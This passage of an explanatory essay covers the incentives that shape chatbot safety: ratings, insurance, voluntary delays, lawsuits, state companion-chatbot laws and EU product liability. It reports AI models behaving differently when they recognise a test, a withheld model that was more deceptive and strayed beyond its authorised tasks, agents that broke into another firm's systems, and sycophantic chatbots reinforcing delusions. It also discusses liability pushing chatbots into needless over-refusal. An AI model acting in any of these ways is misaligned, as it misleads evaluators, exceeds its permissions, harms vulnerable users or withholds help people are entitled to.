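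SOC 2 seems a good precedent for certifying security or accuracy and a poor one for wellbeing. A company that buys software from a careless supplier may lose its own data, so it has a reason to demand a SOC 2 audit. It loses little if the software makes a user lonelier. Schools and health services have more reason to demand a wellbeing certificate, and parents might use one when choosing an app for a child.

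Certifying an AI model's effect on wellbeing would also be harder than crash-testing a car. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a good score may be as poor a guide to ordinary use as the tar rating of a light cigarette. Studying real users avoids that problem but takes time, and even the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI did not settle the main question. Companies now replace their models every few months, so a certificate based on a year's evidence might apply to a model that is no longer sold.

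### Whether buyers respond to a published score

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a score for how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of the questions it fails to answer correctly. This score should interest anyone who relies on a chatbot for facts.

| Model | Setting | Tested in 2026 | Share guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | November | 59% |
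| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | October | 11% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | Not specified | October | 4% |

If two models each failed to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59 percent would give 236 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4 percent would give 16.

Sales don't obviously follow the scores. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing and critics disliked GPT-6.2, but the complaints Forlini describes include its coding. For coding, one early tester recommended Claude Opus 5.5, which guesses almost as often. GPT-6.2 came out in November, so it can't explain October's flat revenue. Google has been gaining customers, but with Neon, a newer model that is not among the four above.

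This is weak evidence that buyers ignore the score, since the models differ in price, speed and many other ways. Some buyers may also have good reason to give the score little weight, because the test measures what a model knows from memory and many businesses have their AI look facts up in documents. Other people may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. Duong and Scott could isolate the effect of a car award because the rules changed while the car stayed the same. A similar study of AI could measure how each model's use changes just after the firm publishes the model's score, and compare that with the change for models whose scores stayed the same.

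### When insurers can enforce safety

Insurers could make AI safer even if buyers ignore ratings, because insurers lose money when a policyholder causes harm. But insurance can make companies more careless. Suppose an AI company expects to pay $10 million a year in claims and could reduce this to $6 million by spending $3 million on safety. Without insurance, the company would gain $1 million by doing so. If an insurer covers all its claims for a fixed $10 million premium, the company has no financial reason to spend the $3 million. If the insurer can check the safety work and cut the premium to $6 million, the company would again gain $1 million.

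*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurers are likely to reduce harm overall. Insurers can make the policyholder bear part of each loss, inspect its safety practices, refuse to cover it, or pay for safety research. They may also underprice a risk to win business, or accept a safety checklist that changes nothing. Trout finds that insurers can help most with rare disasters that hurt third parties, where a company might go bankrupt before paying for the damage and its managers may be overconfident. They can help least with small risks and harm to a product's own buyers, because market pressure already helps with those.

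Trout recommends that governments require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. This is unlikely to happen without a law. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to benefit from the growth of AI insurance, though it did not fund the article.

Harm to users' wellbeing may be an exception to Trout's view of product harm, because users often don't notice it and so put little pressure on the company. Insurers can't easily supply that pressure instead. They have reason to care about harm only if their policyholder might have to pay for it, so they can strengthen the incentive that liability provides but can't replace it.

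Many insurers have so far tried to avoid AI risks. Since January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk has offered American insurers standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A few months earlier, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer their own exclusions. An exclusion can encourage safety in a large company, which must then pay for its own mistakes, but it gives less incentive to a start-up that would go bankrupt after one large claim.

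Other insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has covered some failures of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when a chatbot performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This gives the insurer a reason to test the chatbot carefully. The policy would not pay for losses caused by a chatbot flattering its users if it had done so from the start, because its performance would not have got worse.

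Insurers have the least influence over the largest companies. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. OpenAI now takes in that much in a little over two days, so a threat to withdraw the cover would put little pressure on it.

### Delays that companies chose

AI companies have also promised to restrain themselves. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such measures are still voluntary. Two companies have since accepted delays that might lose them customers.

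OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it was authorised to do. Business customers would also dislike these faults, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public.

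OpenAI's revenue was flat in the two months after it shelved the model. The loss of a major release may have contributed, as may stronger competitors and the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. Nobody outside the company can say how much OpenAI lost in sales because of the delay, if anything.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

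The delay is still notable because Anthropic had just gone public. Mowshowitz had concluded from its stock-market filing in October that the company would not slow down alone. Anthropic's structure gives it some protection from impatient investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Investors had not panicked four days after the announcement, when the shares were 45 percent above their initial price.

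No such structure protects Anthropic from its customers. Its revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, slow by its standards, after a period when Mowshowitz thought its models had fallen behind. Business customers can move to a better model within weeks, so a short delay would probably hurt a company less than a long one. A long delay by one company might also achieve little if its customers moved to a less careful competitor.

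Companies could avoid this problem by slowing down together, but that might break competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways they could cooperate, including testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause if a model proves too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. An agreed pause is legally riskier because, like a cartel, it restricts what competitors produce. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation, and wants legal protection or clearer guidance from the US government.

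Regulators and courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements among competitors. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment. An agreement among AI companies could likewise delay safety improvements, or keep prices high while the companies talked about safety.

In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough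 for joint testing, but companies would probably want firmer protection before agreeing to stop training their models.

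## Lawsuits and laws aimed at chatbots

While the subscribers who sued over a slowdown accuse AI companies of being too careful, dozens of other plaintiffs say that chatbots damaged their mental health or contributed to a relative's death. Chatbot companies have faced such suits since 2024, and investigations and new laws since 2025. It is therefore hard to tell whether companies added today's chatbot safety features because of customer demand or legal pressure.

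### When the safety changes came

Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, came under legal pressure first. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had talked to the app's characters for months. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. The same month, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the passage an error and removed it.

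| Company | Safety change | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | New protections for minors and hourly reminders, announced 22 October 2024 | Garcia sued the same day |
| Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers, December 2024 | Two Texas families sued three days earlier |
| OpenAI | Break reminders, 4 August 2025 | Press reports of delusions among ChatGPT users |
| Meta | Limits on romance and self-harm in chats with teenagers, late August 2025 | Reuters' report, a senator's investigation |
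| OpenAI | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 | The Raines' suit, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | More suits, California's new law, a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| OpenAI | Software that estimates users' ages, January 2026 | Seven more suits, California's law taking effect |
| Meta | Teenagers' access to AI characters paused, January 2026 | New Mexico's trial about to begin |
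| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Florida's suit, an investigation by 42 states |

Most of the larger changes came after legal pressure, but some did not. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update four months before the Raines sued, and added break reminders three weeks before the lawsuit. Anthropic set a minimum age of 18 for Claude when it released the chatbot to the public in 2023, which probably cost it little because most of its revenue came from businesses.

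The order of events does not prove that lawsuits caused the changes. A death that leads to a suit can also alarm a company's staff, so the company might have acted without the suit. New features take time to build, so anything announced on the day of a suit was probably already under way, though the company may have known the suit was coming. So much also happened in autumn 2025 that almost any change would have come soon after some event. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September and senators proposed their ban in October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In between, Garcia (2025) told a Senate hearing that chatbots' memory amounts to a psychiatric profile of children.

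OpenAI also had a commercial reason for its age checks. Once it could tell adults from children, it could relax its restrictions for adults, and Altman said in October 2025 that it would.

The case that legal pressure led to a change is strongest for Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for users under 18, because the company said that news reports and questions from regulators had influenced the decision. Its chief executive said that fewer than one in ten users gave an age under 18. The company therefore risked losing only a small part of its audience, but those users liked the product, and few of them are likely to have asked for the ban.

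The threat of lawsuits did not deter every company. In July 2025, nine months after Garcia sued, Elon Musk's xAI released a flirtatious animated companion called Ani in an app that Apple's store rated suitable for 12-year-olds.

### What plaintiffs and states allege

Private suits have multiplied quickly. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that two advocacy groups filed seven suits on one day in November 2025, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. In February 2026 a California court began coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves.

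OpenAI disputes these accounts. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting round ChatGPT's safeguards. His parents say that ChatGPT also discouraged him from confiding in them, and it could have done both over months of conversation.

It will be hard to establish how often chatbots cause suicides. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect or helped on average. A court has better evidence about a single case because it can read the conversation. Smokers had no record of which cigarettes harmed them, and a teenager who says Instagram made her depressed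 can seldom identify the posts responsible.

The states began to act together in June 2026, when New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It sought information on how the company keeps users engaged, how it treats minors and what it knows about sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Florida sued the same month. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these suits in detail. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

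They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of trying to make users dependent, citing sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence. Texas sued on similar grounds later that month, and Campbell (2026), in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, reported another suit on 17 November.

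OpenAI told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with them on industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states may partly be describing an old product. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all their examples could date from before August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. But Common Sense Media said in October that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

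A drawback of suing over safety claims is that a company can avoid some of the cost by saying less about safety, without changing the product. The states also use OpenAI's admissions about AI agents that broke into another company's systems, so other companies may conclude that publishing such admissions is risky. The FTC's rules on cigarette advertising had a similar effect in 1960, when they stopped both misleading and useful claims about tar.

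Some of the suits concern harm to people other than users, which users have little reason to punish. A widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. California's suit in November was also mainly about harm to people other than users. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards or monitoring.

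### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies to products but not services. Much of the early argument in court has therefore been about whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in Garcia's case, let Garcia's product claims go ahead. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because a flattering answer is an expression but also a result of how the company trained the model. If courts treat sycophancy as expression, strict liability will do little about the fault that matters most for users' judgement.

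The ruling settles less than some accounts suggest, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and other courts do not have to follow her. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that she could not yet consider evidence of what Google and Character.AI had done to fix known problems, which might have changed the outcome for Google. The companies settled with Garcia in January 2026, before the court reached the merits, so no one will find out whether it would have.

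OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service". According to the National Law Review, this will decide the matter if a judge agrees, but plaintiffs can also sue for negligence, which does not require a product. The young woman who beat Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles in March 2026 won on negligence, in a court that declined to apply product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Plaintiffs must prove more to win on negligence, so the companies would pay for some injuries, but fewer than under product liability.

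### Companion chatbot laws

California and New York have passed laws for companion chatbots, meaning those that can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user over time. Customer-service bots are exempt.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. They must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

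California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires companies to have and publish a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images for them. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

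Both laws raise L, the legal cost that a safer company avoids, though by very different amounts for different companies. New York's maximum penalty is $15,000 a day, which OpenAI takes in about every ten seconds at its recent revenue. An app with revenue of $1 million a year takes in about $2,700 a day, so the penalty would be more than five times its daily revenue. The laws may also lower c, the cost of being safe. If only one app interrupts its users, some will leave for its rivals, but they have less reason to leave if every app must interrupt them.

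The notices are supposed to raise *a*, the share of the safety benefit that users see and weigh, but they probably raise it only slightly. Most users already know that a chatbot is a machine but don't know how it affects them. Cheng and colleagues also found that advice swayed people just as much when they believed it came from an AI.

Neither law requires a chatbot to be candid or forbids it from encouraging people to keep chatting. An early version of California's bill would have restricted features that reward people for excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. A company can therefore owe $1,000 for omitting a reminder but nothing under either law if its chatbot flatters a user into quarrelling with her family.

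In December 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to challenge state AI rules. Even if those challenges succeed, people can still sue over injuries, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argues.

### Europe's Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled much of what American courts are still arguing about. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI used over the internet, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there will mostly have to rely on the old rules, because a directive generally does not bind private companies until national law puts it into effect.

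A chatbot released before the deadline stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification counts as a new product, and companies replace their models every few months. So most people in Europe will probably be using chatbots covered by the new rules within a year.

The directive mainly raises q, the share of injuries for which a company pays. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is too technically complex to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. These powers matter for chatbots because an injured user cannot inspect how the company trained the model.

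Suppose a safeguard costs $2 per user each year and reduces the risk of a serious injury by one in a million, and that each injury the company has to pay for costs it $5 million. If the company expects to pay for one injury in ten, the safeguard saves it 50 cents per user (0.000001 × 0.1 × $5 million). If the new rules raised that share to one in two, the safeguard would save $2.50 per user and be worth its cost even if no user cared about it. Nobody yet knows how much the directive will raise the share of injuries companies pay for, and European courts usually award much less than $5 million.

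The directive also covers psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised. Diagnosable depression might qualify, but loneliness, wasted evenings and slightly worse judgement would not. So q stays at zero for most of what wellbeing-oriented AI is meant to improve. The directive does not treat information as a product, which could lead to the same argument over sycophancy as in Florida.

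### The case against intervention

Rules cost large companies less per user to follow. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, a company with 50,000 users pays $10 per user, while one with 900 million pays about a twentieth of a cent. A small company that cannot get insurance also bears the full risk of a lawsuit. OpenAI may sincerely want its rivals to be careful when it asks for industry-wide rules, but such rules would also make it harder for new competitors to start.

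Strict rules can remove the more careful products first. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that mostly gave answers its staff had written in advance, closed in June 2025, and its founder put much of the blame on the cost of getting federal authorisation. That August, Illinois banned AI therapy. The makers of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, stopped offering it there, but people in Illinois could still describe their problems to ChatGPT.

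Some of the lost help may be valuable. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College, 210 adults with mental health problems either used a chatbot built for therapy or went on a waiting list, and the chatbot users' symptoms improved much more. The researchers watched the conversations and could step in, so an unsupervised chatbot might do worse. But many people who confide in a chatbot have no therapist and may have nobody else to talk to. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing a stricter bill on the day he signed the companion law. He thought the bill was so broad that it might stop minors from using chatbots at all.

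Liability also pushes companies towards caution because it punishes only one kind of mistake. A family may sue if a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, but nobody is likely to find out if it recites a hotline number and ends a conversation that was helping. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude usually answered the least risky questions and refused the most dangerous ones, but Google's Gemini often did not give even basic statistics.

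Detecting who is at risk does not solve this problem. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag about 1.1 million and wrongly flag about 8 million, so nearly nine in ten of those flagged would not be at risk. These false flags are a good argument against cutting off everyone the filter flags, but a weak one against offering them a hotline number and continuing the conversation.

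The objections therefore apply more to some rules than to others. A ban on therapy chatbots withholds help from everyone, while requiring chatbots to respond sensibly to suicidal users affects other users almost not at all. Small companies could also have lighter reporting duties while meeting the same safety standards.

Lawmakers can also require the wrong safeguard. It is easy to check whether a chatbot shows the three-hour reminder, but few people talk to one for that long without stopping. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only a few minutes a day. Someone who becomes dependent over months of short conversations might never see the reminder. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that telling a distressed, isolated person that their only confidant is not human could make them feel worse.

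From July 2027, companies must also report to California how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. A company can raise that number by showing the referral to anyone who mentions feeling sad, much as cigarette makers lowered their tar ratings. The number also will not show whether any of the users got help.
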